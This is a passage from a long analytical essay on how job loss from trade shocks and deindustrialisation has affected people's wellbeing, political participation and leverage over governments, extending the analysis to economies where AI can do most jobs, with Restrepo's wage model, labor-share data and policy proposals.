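Studies of Chinese imports cover hundreds of places, so they are less likely than the story of one city to reflect unusual local politics. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared parts of the United States whose industries faced different amounts of competition from China between 1990 and 2007. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, annual earnings fell by about $550 per adult, while government payments rose by about $58 per person.

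Most of the extra payments came from general programs such as medical, disability and retirement benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created for workers who lost their jobs to imports, accounted for less than 1% of the increase. As in the British coalfields, general entitlements provided much more support than policies aimed at the people affected. But the extra payments replaced only a small part of the lost income.

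Import competition also reduced local tax revenue and public services, according to research reviewed in *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). National payments to individuals could therefore rise while a town's own government cut back.

The 2025 study follows both places and workers until 2019. After 2010, the places hit by imports gained more jobs than they had lost, mainly in lower-paid services such as shops, restaurants, schools and health care. The people who took these jobs were often young, female, college-educated or born abroad. Former factory workers were more likely to have stopped working or to be earning less, and few had moved away. Employers in these places needed workers again, but mostly hired people other than the former factory workers, which statistics on a town's recovery can hide.

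Politicians paid attention to these places from early on, but only on trade. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, examined votes in the US House of Representatives from 1990 to 2010. Members whose districts faced more Chinese competition voted for more protection on trade bills, but didn't change how they voted on other bills. They were no more likely to lose their seats, perhaps because their trade votes satisfied their constituents.

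We would expect this of individual politicians if votes matter. But it did little for the districts, because a member who represented one faithfully could still be outnumbered on every important vote. In 2000, the House voted 237–197 for permanent normal trade relations with China, which encouraged more imports.

The districts had more influence once they could help decide national elections. Places exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to elect politicians from the right wing of the Republican Party, according to Equitable Growth (2025). Donald Trump promised tariffs in 2016 and won the presidency by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than one percentage point. In 2018 he placed tariffs on many Chinese goods.

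*Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson, found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had no clear effect on employment in the industries they protected, while other countries' retaliation led to job losses, mainly in farming. Yet people in the places the tariffs protected became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. The government was responding to what many of these voters wanted, but not in a way that met their need for work. Voters can get a government's attention without getting effective help, particularly when they can't easily tell whether a policy has worked.

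The federal government treated farmers more generously than displaced factory workers, paying farmers about $23 billion to make up for lost exports. Benjamin Hyman found in 2018 that workers who received Trade Adjustment Assistance, which pays for retraining, earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who didn't, although the yearly gain faded. Yet Congress let the program's authority to accept new workers lapse in July 2022. Farmers were still producing something the country wanted, which may have helped them. But they were also well organized and important to the president's party, so the comparison doesn't show that being needed made the difference.

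### Why money, attention and self-government moved differently

Payments to individuals held up best because they didn't depend on anyone's continuing interest in a place. Once a law entitles disabled or unemployed people to an income, politicians have to act to take it away. The payments rose as the work disappeared, which supports the view that law matters and counts against the strong claim that institutions respond to people only when they need their work. But the payments were far smaller than the lost wages, and much of the money went only to people who were considered too ill to work.

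Political attention depended more on whether a place could make trouble for a government than on whether its workers were needed. Coalfield members of Parliament could vote against a bill, and industrial states could swing a presidential election. Youngstown's experience shows that such leverage doesn't always work. Governments also responded more often with cheap or visible measures, such as business parks and tariffs, than with large transfers of money.

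Self-government was most vulnerable to the loss of industry, because local governments need local taxpayers. A city that can't pay its bills depends on a higher government, which may set its own terms. This gives some support to the view that institutions respond to the people they need, though Michigan could have passed a different law that provided money without imposing an emergency manager.

Governments and firms showed little sign of feeling a duty to these places as such. The miners' pensions are the best example of a moral debt that a government eventually paid. U.S. Steel's workers had a similar claim and got almost nothing. The main difference seems to be that the miners had lawmakers willing to press their claim.

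All these places were in countries that still needed most of their workers. People working elsewhere paid the taxes that funded benefits in Maerdy and Flint. People who lost their jobs could also look for work in the rest of the economy. Youngstown lost more than a quarter of its population between 1970 and 1987, and about 350,000 more people now commute out of the former British coalfields than into them. If workers across a whole country were in Maerdy's position, no working majority would be left elsewhere to fund their benefits.

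## What losing work does to people and to collective action

People whose work a government no longer needed could still vote, march and organize, and the government might then have to keep listening to them. But losing work may make people less willing or able to act together. Votes and the threat of revolt would then weaken along with the leverage people had as workers.

### Anomie, ambition and crime

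In 1893 Durkheim used anomie to describe industries without settled rules. In *Suicide* (1897), he applied the idea to people's desires. He thought human wants have no natural limit, so people can be content only if society gives them a rough idea of what someone in their position can expect. A sudden change of fortune makes those expectations useless. After Vienna's stock market crashed in 1873, suicides in the city rose from 141 in 1872 to 216 in 1874. Durkheim argued that poverty couldn't be the reason, because suicides also rose during booms, and very poor places such as Ireland and Calabria had few suicides.

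*Suicide* also describes a danger that Durkheim called egoism. People with few ties to any group are more likely to kill themselves, and he thought this explained the higher suicide rates among unmarried people. By this reasoning, people without jobs could face both dangers even with a secure income.

Merton gave anomie a different meaning in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938). He argued that American culture urged everyone to get rich but gave many people no legitimate way to do it. Some people conform anyway, and some turn to crime. Some give up on success but keep following the rules, while others withdraw altogether, as he thought vagrants and addicts had. A few rebel and try to replace the goals and the rules. Only the rebels try to change institutions, and Merton's theory doesn't predict how many there will be.

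The criminologists Steven Messner and Richard Rosenfeld took up Merton's idea in *Crime and the American Dream* (1994). They argued that crime rises where the economy dominates other institutions, because families, schools and governments that serve mainly to help people make money become less able to restrain people from crime. In 1997 they tested this by comparing homicide rates in 45 countries. Countries whose welfare systems did more to protect people from the market had fewer homicides, even after they allowed for other differences between the countries. The comparison can't prove that welfare prevented killings, since countries with generous welfare often have other advantages, such as courts that people trust. If welfare did prevent killings, then income that people receive without working can help reduce violence.

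A peaceful population may still have given up on getting anything from its government, and the best-known study of unemployment describes one that had.

### Marienthal

Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, depended on a textile factory that began to close in 1929. Marcus writes in *Austria* that the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the village to settle an argument about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published their answer in *Marienthal* in 1933.

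Their team spent about 120 working days in the village, mostly in the winter and spring of 1931–32. It ran a clothing drive, free medical clinics and a dressmaking course to have a useful role there. The team kept files on all 478 families, collected time sheets from 80 people, took down 62 life histories, and went through the records of the library and clubs. They also watched the main street from a hidden window. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice while walking along it, compared with only about one-sixth of the women, who still had households to run. One man wrote only "In the meantime midday comes around" on his time sheet for the late morning.

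The researchers sorted families by how they were coping. "Unbroken" families still made plans and looked for work. "Resigned" families kept their homes in order and cared for their children, but had no plans and expected nothing. The rest were broken, either in despair or so apathetic that they neglected even their children. The book estimates that 23% of the village's families were unbroken, 70% resigned and 7% broken. An earlier summary, *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932), put the broken share at 39%, but that figure probably comes from about 100 especially needy families whom the team knew best.

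People had far more free time and did less with it. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had recently added to its stock. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, despite a discount for the unemployed. Subscriptions to a lighter party paper fell by only 27%, although it cost more than twice as much. The local party lost a third of its members, even after cutting its fees to almost nothing. Clubs that saved people money did better. The cycling club, which helped with insurance, kept its members, and the cremation society grew by 19%.

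Election turnout stayed above 90%, and the Social Democrats won about 80% of the vote in both 1929 and 1932. Voting was compulsory in Austria, so this is weak evidence that people still cared about politics. But it suggests that formal power can outlast the activity that makes it useful. Election results barely changed while the people who might have held the party to its promises were leaving it.

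Some of the conflict that remained was between neighbors. Anonymous reports of people working while drawing unemployment relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of those 28 proved unfounded. Neighbors also brought each other soup, and local officials thought public spirit was about the same as before.

Poverty could explain much of this, because families were living on about a quarter of normal wages. In Lazarsfeld's summary, average monthly income was 34 schillings for the unbroken, 30 for the resigned and 23 for the broken. About 60 people had also emigrated, probably including some of the most energetic. The study has no comparison group for most of its findings. It does have one for the children, whose Christmas wishes cost about a third as much as those of children from nearby villages.

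The result also didn't hold everywhere. Jahoda and her colleagues noted that political conflict had cooled in Marienthal just as it was becoming more violent in Germany. But in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008), Gary King and colleagues found that the Nazis gained most from groups such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who had lost money though they were at little risk of unemployment. Unemployed people were more likely to turn to the Communists.

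### What a job supplies besides pay

In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), Jahoda tried to work out what the people of Marienthal had been missing. She argued that besides providing pay, a job structures people's day, brings them into regular contact with people outside the family, involves them in purposes larger than their own, gives them a recognized status, and keeps them active. People can find these things elsewhere, but a job supplies them even to people who wouldn't have looked for them. Several of these things also help people organize, as they did in unions.

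An experiment in Bangladesh separated the effect of work from the effect of pay. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, studied 745 Rohingya refugees who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. Bangladesh doesn't let them work legally, and many spent hours each day doing nothing. The researchers randomly divided 149 blocks of the camps into three groups for eight weeks:

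- In 83 blocks, participants got a job recording what their neighbors were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. They earned about 450 taka ($5.30) a week.
- In 33 blocks, participants received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey.
- In 33 blocks, participants received only 50 taka a week for the same survey.

The job improved an index of mental and social well-being by 0.21 units compared with the group that received 50 taka. Cash alone improved it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Workers were about 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed, and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. After the eight weeks, about 70% offered to work another week without pay. Most of them chose this over a short survey that paid up to $2.50, about as much as the average participant had in savings.

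The results support only part of Jahoda's list. The job led to few extra conversations, and workers who received a calendar of their shifts did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week. The clearest difference was in how much people thought they mattered to their families. Men felt more valued with the job and less valued with only cash, while women felt more valued with either. Workers' well-being also fell with each day since their last shift, which suggests that doing the work helped, not just having a job.

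The refugees had lost their homes and often relatives, and had few other ways to fill their time, so work may matter less to people with more choices. But the experiment is strong evidence that money doesn't replace everything a job provides. It also took place where almost nobody had regular work, so lacking a job seems to have been harmful even where it was common.

In 2020, a program in Marienthal began offering a guaranteed job to long-term unemployed people. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, used random assignment and comparisons with similar towns, and found that the jobs improved people's well-being but not their physical health. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), they reported that people due to join the program felt better and had gained status and social inclusion before they started work. Those early gains can't have come from the work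 itself, but may have come from being wanted or from relief about money.

### Deaths after job loss

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the first year after the job loss, their death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected, and 20 years later it was still 10% to 15% higher. The death rate tended to rise more among men who lost more of their earnings, so lost income was probably part of the cause.

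Job losses also harm whole communities. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compared 29 American manufacturing counties in areas where a car plant closed with 83 in areas where the plants stayed open. Overdose rates in the two groups were similar beforehand. Five years after a closure, opioid overdoses were killing 8.6 more working-age adults per 100,000 each year than the comparison would predict, against a rate of about 12 where plants stayed open. The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, many of whom would have been too young to have worked at the plant for long but may have lost the prospect of a job there.

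Pierce and Schott (2018), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, found a similar pattern after Congress made normal trade relations with China permanent in 2000. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in how exposed a county's industries were to the change added 2 to 3 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year, when the average had been 5. But they found little effect on suicide. This weakens the case for explaining these deaths by Durkheim's anomie, though some of the overdoses may have been unidentified suicides.

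The cause remains unclear. In the American Economic Association's *Numbing the China shock* (2020), Schott suggested two possible explanations, neither of which depends on despair: workers who went onto disability benefits may have gained access to more painkillers, or people may have started selling drugs to replace lost income.

The collapse of industry in eastern Europe in the 1990s suggests that governments may be able to make the loss of work less deadly. In *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (2023), Gábor Scheiring and colleagues used data on 52 Hungarian towns and 514 Russian ones. They found that men were more likely to die in towns that lost more industrial jobs, partly because of heavy drinking. Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia, but they concluded that its social and economic policies offset some of the damage.

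Heavy drinking and drug use look more like Merton's withdrawal than his rebellion. They also weaken a community's ability to act, because people who are ill or addicted are less likely to run a campaign or attend meetings.

### How unemployment can both lower and raise turnout

Americans who lose their jobs usually become less likely to vote. In *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (2018), Aytaç, Rau and Stokes analyzed large government surveys from the 20 national elections between 1974 and 2014. Losing a job clearly reduced reported turnout in 18 of them. The drop was between 7 and 8 percentage points both in 1982, when unemployment was at its highest, and in 2000, when it was at its lowest.

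Yet *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (Burden and Wichowsky, 2014) found that high unemployment in a county raises turnout there. Both findings can hold because most voters still have jobs, even in a recession. Suppose 60% of people with jobs vote, and 50% of people without. If unemployment rises from 5% to 10% and both rates stay the same, turnout falls from 59.5% to 59%. But if the recession worries people who still have jobs enough that 62% of them vote, turnout rises to 60.8%.

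Recessions also bring some unemployed people back to the polls. Aytaç and colleagues found that when national unemployment was above about 5.7%, people who had been out of work for longer were usually more likely to vote than those who had just lost their jobs. In 1982, someone who had been unemployed for about three months was 3.8 percentage points more likely to vote than someone unemployed for a few weeks, compared with 1.1 points in 2000.

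A study described in Washington Monthly's *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote* (2012) compared people who lost their jobs in the four weeks before an election with people who lost theirs in the four weeks after it. The two groups should otherwise be similar. Job loss made people less likely to vote in states with low unemployment and more likely to vote in states with high unemployment.

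Aytaç and colleagues think that blame explains the difference. When unemployment is low, people without work tend to blame themselves, and politicians ignore them. When it is high, opposition candidates blame the government, which makes unemployed people angry enough to vote. The researchers tested this on about 750 unemployed Americans shortly before the 2016 election. Some read a story about a woman struggling to find work, which made them feel less guilty but didn't increase their stated intention to vote. Others also read a passage blaming politicians for unemployment. They became angrier, and their stated intention to vote rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and by about half a point among those who hadn't voted in 2012. The experiment didn't measure actual voting, but it suggests that unemployed people can overcome apathy if somebody gives them someone to blame.

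Another, simpler explanation is that people with less work have more time to follow politics. In *Employment, Wages, and Voter Turnout*, Charles and Stephens found that higher wages and employment reduced turnout in elections for governor but not in presidential elections, which even busy people hear about. This explanation fits Marienthal poorly, because people there had plenty of time but stopped reading the newspaper.

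If nearly everyone lost their job, few worried workers would be left to raise turnout, so it would depend on whether unemployed people voted. The American evidence gives some reason to think they would, since they are more likely to vote when many others are out of work and a politician takes up their cause. But in the elections studied, unemployment was never much above 10%, and most people who lost a job could expect to find another.

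### Unemployed people who organized

Unemployed people can't strike, but in Argentina they gained leverage by blocking roads. After the government privatized the state oil company, YPF, in the early 1990s, the company cut most of its jobs. In June 1996, residents of Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, two oil towns in Patagonia, blocked the roads for almost a week, until the provincial governor came to negotiate and promised help. Unemployed people across the country copied them and became known as *piqueteros*, or picketers.

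Candelaria Garay's *Social Policy and Collective Action* (2007) argues that the movement grew partly because the government responded by giving protesters places on small work programs, which local associations could help run. The programs gave unemployed people a common demand and a practical reason to join a group. In 2002, during a severe economic crisis, the government began paying a benefit to about 2 million unemployed heads of household.

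Marienthal's relief system may have made it harder for unemployed people to act together. Each family had its own claim, which it could lose if a neighbor reported it, and nobody could get more by joining an organization. So whether people without work can act together may depend partly on how they receive their income.

The *piqueteros* are good evidence that people can win concessions from a government that has no use for their labor. As with the Swing riots, their power came from the harm they could cause. But a roadblock works only if the road carries something other people need and the government is reluctant to clear it by force. In June 2002, police killed two protesters near Buenos Aires. The public outcry pushed President Eduardo Duhalde to call early elections, which he wouldn't have done if voters hadn't cared. Some organizers had learned their skills in unions, and a generation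 that had never worked would have to learn them somewhere else.

### Income, status or the work itself

Retired people have also stopped working, but few of them become as unhappy as the unemployed. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans over many years and found that unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though their daily lives hardly changed. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied afterward as before. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet society's expectation that people work, which no longer applies once they retire.

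If lost status is the main problem, the harm could shrink when everyone loses work at once. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain, particularly men, felt less bad where more of the people around them were also unemployed. But it could take a long time for people to stop judging one another by their jobs. People who felt no shame or grievance about being out of work might also see less reason to organize and protest. In Marienthal, low expectations made life easier to bear without improving it.

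There is also strong evidence that losing income harms people. It includes the worse condition of Marienthal's poorest families, the higher death rates among Pennsylvania workers who lost the most pay, and the difference between Hungary and Russia. If money matters most, a generous payment to everyone would prevent much of the harm and leave people better able to take part in politics. But a government that cut the payment would also weaken the people most likely to object to the cut.

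The Rohingya experiment is the best evidence that work itself matters, since cash did so little. If work does matter in itself, neither money nor a change in attitudes would be enough after everyone lost their jobs. People would need other activities that other people relied on. Retirement suggests that this need is weaker for people who have already had a working life or have found other things to do.

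People may not need much work, though. The refugees worked only seven or eight hours a week. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed British adults as they moved in and out of jobs, and found that working up to eight hours a week benefited their mental health about as much as working full-time. Sharing out the remaining jobs might therefore keep many people well. It would do less for their leverage, because an employer that needs each person for only one day a week loses little if one of them leaves.

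## What changes if AI can do most jobs

### How far people are still needed in late 2026

American businesses still depend heavily on human work. People outside farming worked 0.2% more hours in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But workers received 52.7% of the value of what those businesses produced, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was 66.2% in late 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Corporate profits have reached a record share of national income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

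Workers' falling share of income is weak evidence that AI has made people less necessary. The share has been falling for decades, which GDN Online attributes to weaker unions, factories moving overseas, automation and possibly, more recently, AI. Weaker unions reduce workers' bargaining power without making employers need them any less. Hourly compensation also still grew by 0.7% after inflation over the year, though output per hour grew by 2.4%.

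AI seems to have affected young workers most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering millions of Americans through June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it began before generative AI, so AI may not have caused all of it.

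Most young people who miss out on these jobs may be finding others. Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among new American graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

Danish records show a similar pattern inside firms. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that had started using AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind that trend than employment at other firms. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, and wages didn't change. These firms employ too few people to affect Danish employment as a whole.

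In both countries, employers have mostly hired fewer people instead of dismissing workers. So people with jobs have kept most of their leverage, but those who never get hired can't withhold work or join a union.

Some industries, including call centers, have lost jobs overall. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centers worldwide employed 5.3% fewer people in October than at their peak in December 2023. Even there, AI can also create work. Fortune (2026) reported in May that offshore call centers were still growing, and one explanation is that AI translation makes it easier to hire people in other countries.

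AI can do much more than these employment figures suggest. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for the company's newest public model and about 21% for two other recent models. The index covers only work that people can do on a computer, so it leaves out jobs such as nursing and building.

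### How soon AI might do the rest

Forecasts of full automation differ by decades, partly because of how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

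In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

People who run AI companies expect faster change. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* notes Amodei's May 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Developers see new systems before anyone else, but they also benefit when investors believe those systems will be powerful. The Remote Labor Index supports their view of how fast AI is improving, but the payroll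 data suggest that employers may take much longer to do without people.

### Why wages could hold up while labor's share disappears

Restrepo models how wages would change under artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do every kind of valuable human work with computers. Restrepo assumes computing power keeps growing without limit. In the model, computers do physical work by controlling machines. Restrepo also argues that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch in work such as therapy.

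In the model, bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing. It probably includes growing food, producing energy, moving goods, doing science and policing. Supplementary work can stay at the same level without holding back the rest of the economy. Restrepo suggests it could include crafts, hospitality, design and judging court cases.

In the model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If some of it could be done only by people, their limited numbers would hold back everything else, and their pay would rise until companies found it cheaper to use computers. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because computing is more valuable elsewhere. But this gives people little leverage, because the economy could grow without the jobs that still depended on them.

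The cost of computing limits what people can earn. Suppose it takes 20 units of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere. Replacing the accountant then costs $60 an hour, so no employer will pay her more than that. Competition also stops employers from paying her much less, because hiring her frees up $60 worth of computing. Companies haven't automated some supplementary work because the people doing it earn less than it would cost to replace them.

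Now suppose 100 people do the accountant's kind of work while the supply of computing grows:

| Units of computing per hour | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Labor's share | Output lost if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 18,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 198,000 | $600,000 | $6,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

Each worker earns $60 an hour in every row. As computers produce more and more, the workers' share shrinks, and so does the damage workers could do by striking.

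Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people do now, they would produce as much as they used to earn. A competitive economy uses people where they add the most, so they must earn at least that much outside the zone.

The argument applies to workers as a group, so some workers could still lose. It also assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. If people in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to compete with AI companies for them, and wages could fall. Restrepo expects this effect to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if wages fell, total income from wages and land would still rise, but that wouldn't help people who rent their homes.

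How people reach this future depends on what holds AI back. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but companies don't yet know how to automate some tasks, each breakthrough can suddenly reduce some people's pay. Meanwhile, people doing the remaining bottleneck work could earn very high wages. They would have great leverage for a while, like the dockworkers who won limits on automation, but there might be too few of them to protect everyone else.

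Computing could be scarce for some time. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and puts a human brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, the world's computers together matched only about 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is very rough, because capacity has grown since 2023 and a computer may need much less computing than a brain to do a particular job.

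### What AI would remove, weaken or leave

People influence institutions in several ways, and AI would affect some of these ways more than others. The table assumes that AI can do most jobs, including most work for the state, and that it reliably follows instructions from the people in charge.

| Source of influence | Effect of AI | What could preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Removes most of their force | Laws or contracts that keep machines out |
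| Taxes on wages | Removes most of the revenue | Little, once wages are a small share of income |
| Soldiers and officials | Removes the need for most of them | Rules that require people in these jobs |
| Customers' spending | Weakens it | Income from property or the state |
| Revolt | May strengthen it, then weakens it | Human soldiers and police |
| Votes | Leaves the right, but with less behind it | Independent courts and organized voters |
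| Property | Leaves it, and makes it more important | Wide ownership and reliable enforcement |

Strikes would lose force at different times in different jobs. An employer can ignore a strike as soon as machines can do the strikers' work, even if people still do it more cheaply, so workers could lose their leverage well before they lose their jobs. In the accountant's case, a strike would cost the employer only the difference between her wage and the $60 it takes to replace her.

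Taxes on wages would raise less as the labor share fell. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labor as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here 1 − α is labor's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxed wages shrink when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of GDP when labor's share is 60%, but only 9.5% when it is 10%. Governments could tax spending instead, but if people are spending money the government gave them, the tax only recovers some of it, and the government still depends on whoever supplied the money.

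Governments would probably depend on AI companies and their owners, who could then threaten to leave, as people do in the exit game. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies already avoid tax by moving patents and other intangible property to low-tax countries. Data centers are harder to move, which gives governments some leverage. Governments would bargain with the companies, and most people would have no part in it unless their votes still counted.

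AI could replace officials more easily than soldiers, because officials do much of their work on computers. Citizens would be safer if AI replaced officials first, since human soldiers can refuse to shoot. The state would still need a few engineers to maintain its machines. They might be able to stop a government from abusing people, but nobody could count on them to do so.

Customers would still affect which products companies made, because a company that ignored them would lose sales to its rivals. But companies as a group would have little reason to keep people rich enough to buy things. Suppose companies pay $100 in tax, the government gives the money to people, and people spend it on goods that cost $80 to make. The companies get their $100 back, but they have used $80 of resources to make goods that they have, in effect, given away. They would do better to use those resources for their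 owners, or to make things to sell to one another.

The threat of revolt might grow at first and then decline. The economist Branko Milanovic writes in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence* that AI could leave some people without any usable skills, and that governments would face a political problem if this "surplus population" reached 15% or 20% of the labor force. These people would have a grievance and time to act on it. Governments would have reason to make concessions while they still depended on human police and soldiers, some of whom would have relatives who had lost their work. They would have much less reason once machines could put down a revolt.

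If AI took most people's jobs, they would still have the right to vote, and those living on state payments would be a large majority. But they might not vote together, since people who depend on the same benefits often support opposing parties. Wealth could also determine what governments offered them. Paul Krugman argues that high taxes on the rich and strict regulation would probably have contained AI's harm in the middle of the twentieth century, but that AI is arriving when a few billionaires already have enormous political influence. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions in a highly concentrated economy as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very serious one.

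Property would become more important because most income would go to people who owned computing power. But most people own too little to live on, and those who sold their shares early to pay for food would have nothing later. Owners would still depend on the state to enforce their property rights.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Irwin and colleagues compare a government funded by AI revenue with rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that most citizens of those states live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Oman, which used its oil money to build schools and clinics.

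An oil state still needs soldiers to hold its oil fields and clerks to pay the soldiers, and either group can turn against the ruler. It also needs buyers for its oil. Iran's exports collapsed after the United States brought back sanctions in 2018, because most foreign customers were afraid to buy. A government whose machines could grow food, generate power and fight would be vulnerable in fewer ways. It might still depend on foreign computer chips, but that dependence would give leverage to other governments and chipmakers, not to its own citizens.

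AI could harm accountability more than oil does, though in other ways oil is worse. Some of the countries leading in AI were established democracies long before AI, as Norway was before it found oil. Oil money also usually goes straight to the government, while AI revenue goes first to private companies. A government can share in that revenue only by taxing it or buying shares in the companies, and citizens can try to influence those decisions.

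Qatar needs very little labor from its citizens, yet it treats them much better than the migrants whose work it needs most. Migrants do almost all the work in private companies, while most Qataris with jobs work for the state. Citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care and education. Their treatment is strong evidence that being a citizen can count for more than being needed at work. But Qataris can't vote the emir out. They are also only about a tenth of the population, so they are cheap to support, and the ruling family relies on their loyalty.

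### How institutions have responded so far

Governments are under less public pressure to act than the forecasts might suggest. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that many people fear losing their job to AI, but a majority seem optimistic about its overall effect. Answers vary by age group and with how pollsters word the questions. The paper suggests that people may be undecided because researchers are too. Current models differ widely on which occupations AI threatens.

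The same paper argues that AI's need for computing has concentrated capital in a few technology companies and increased their interest in regulatory capture, meaning influence over the agencies meant to regulate them. It warns that this, combined with AI's effects on work, could strain democracy unless governments gradually introduce new policies.

American lawmakers have mostly proposed to measure job losses from AI or to halt its advanced development. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. The act has not become law. A lasting ban would keep people needed for work, but any country that refused to join could gain an advantage over those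 that joined.

California lawmakers passed a bill to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He had already vetoed bills to require human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks. Voters elected these politicians while employers still needed nearly everyone, so being needed didn't guarantee that workers would get these laws.

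Unions argue that workers should use their leverage now, and the 2023 strike by American film and television writers is some evidence for this. About 11,500 writers went on strike for almost five months. Their contract lets studios use AI but bars them from cutting a writer's pay or credit by treating AI output as a writer's work. The writers won these terms when AI couldn't yet write a usable script, which is probably one reason the studios agreed. But the contract expires, and each new one depends on the leverage writers have at the time.

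Because employers have so far adjusted to AI mainly by hiring less, unions may also find it easier to protect their members than to help newcomers. A union could accept a smaller workforce in return for job security, as dockworkers did when shipping containers arrived. Its current members would keep their jobs, but fewer people in the next generation would have any leverage.

### Proposals to keep people needed

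One proposal is to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) describes a new book in which the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI's effect on democracy depends on how people develop and use it. The payroll study gives the proposal some support. In occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their work, employment has stayed level or grown, especially among experienced workers.

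Irwin and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's view that workers share in the gains from technology only if it makes their own work more valuable and they have enough bargaining power to demand a share. In Britain from about 1790 to 1830, output per worker rose quickly while wages stagnated, and power looms left the hand-weavers they replaced worse off.

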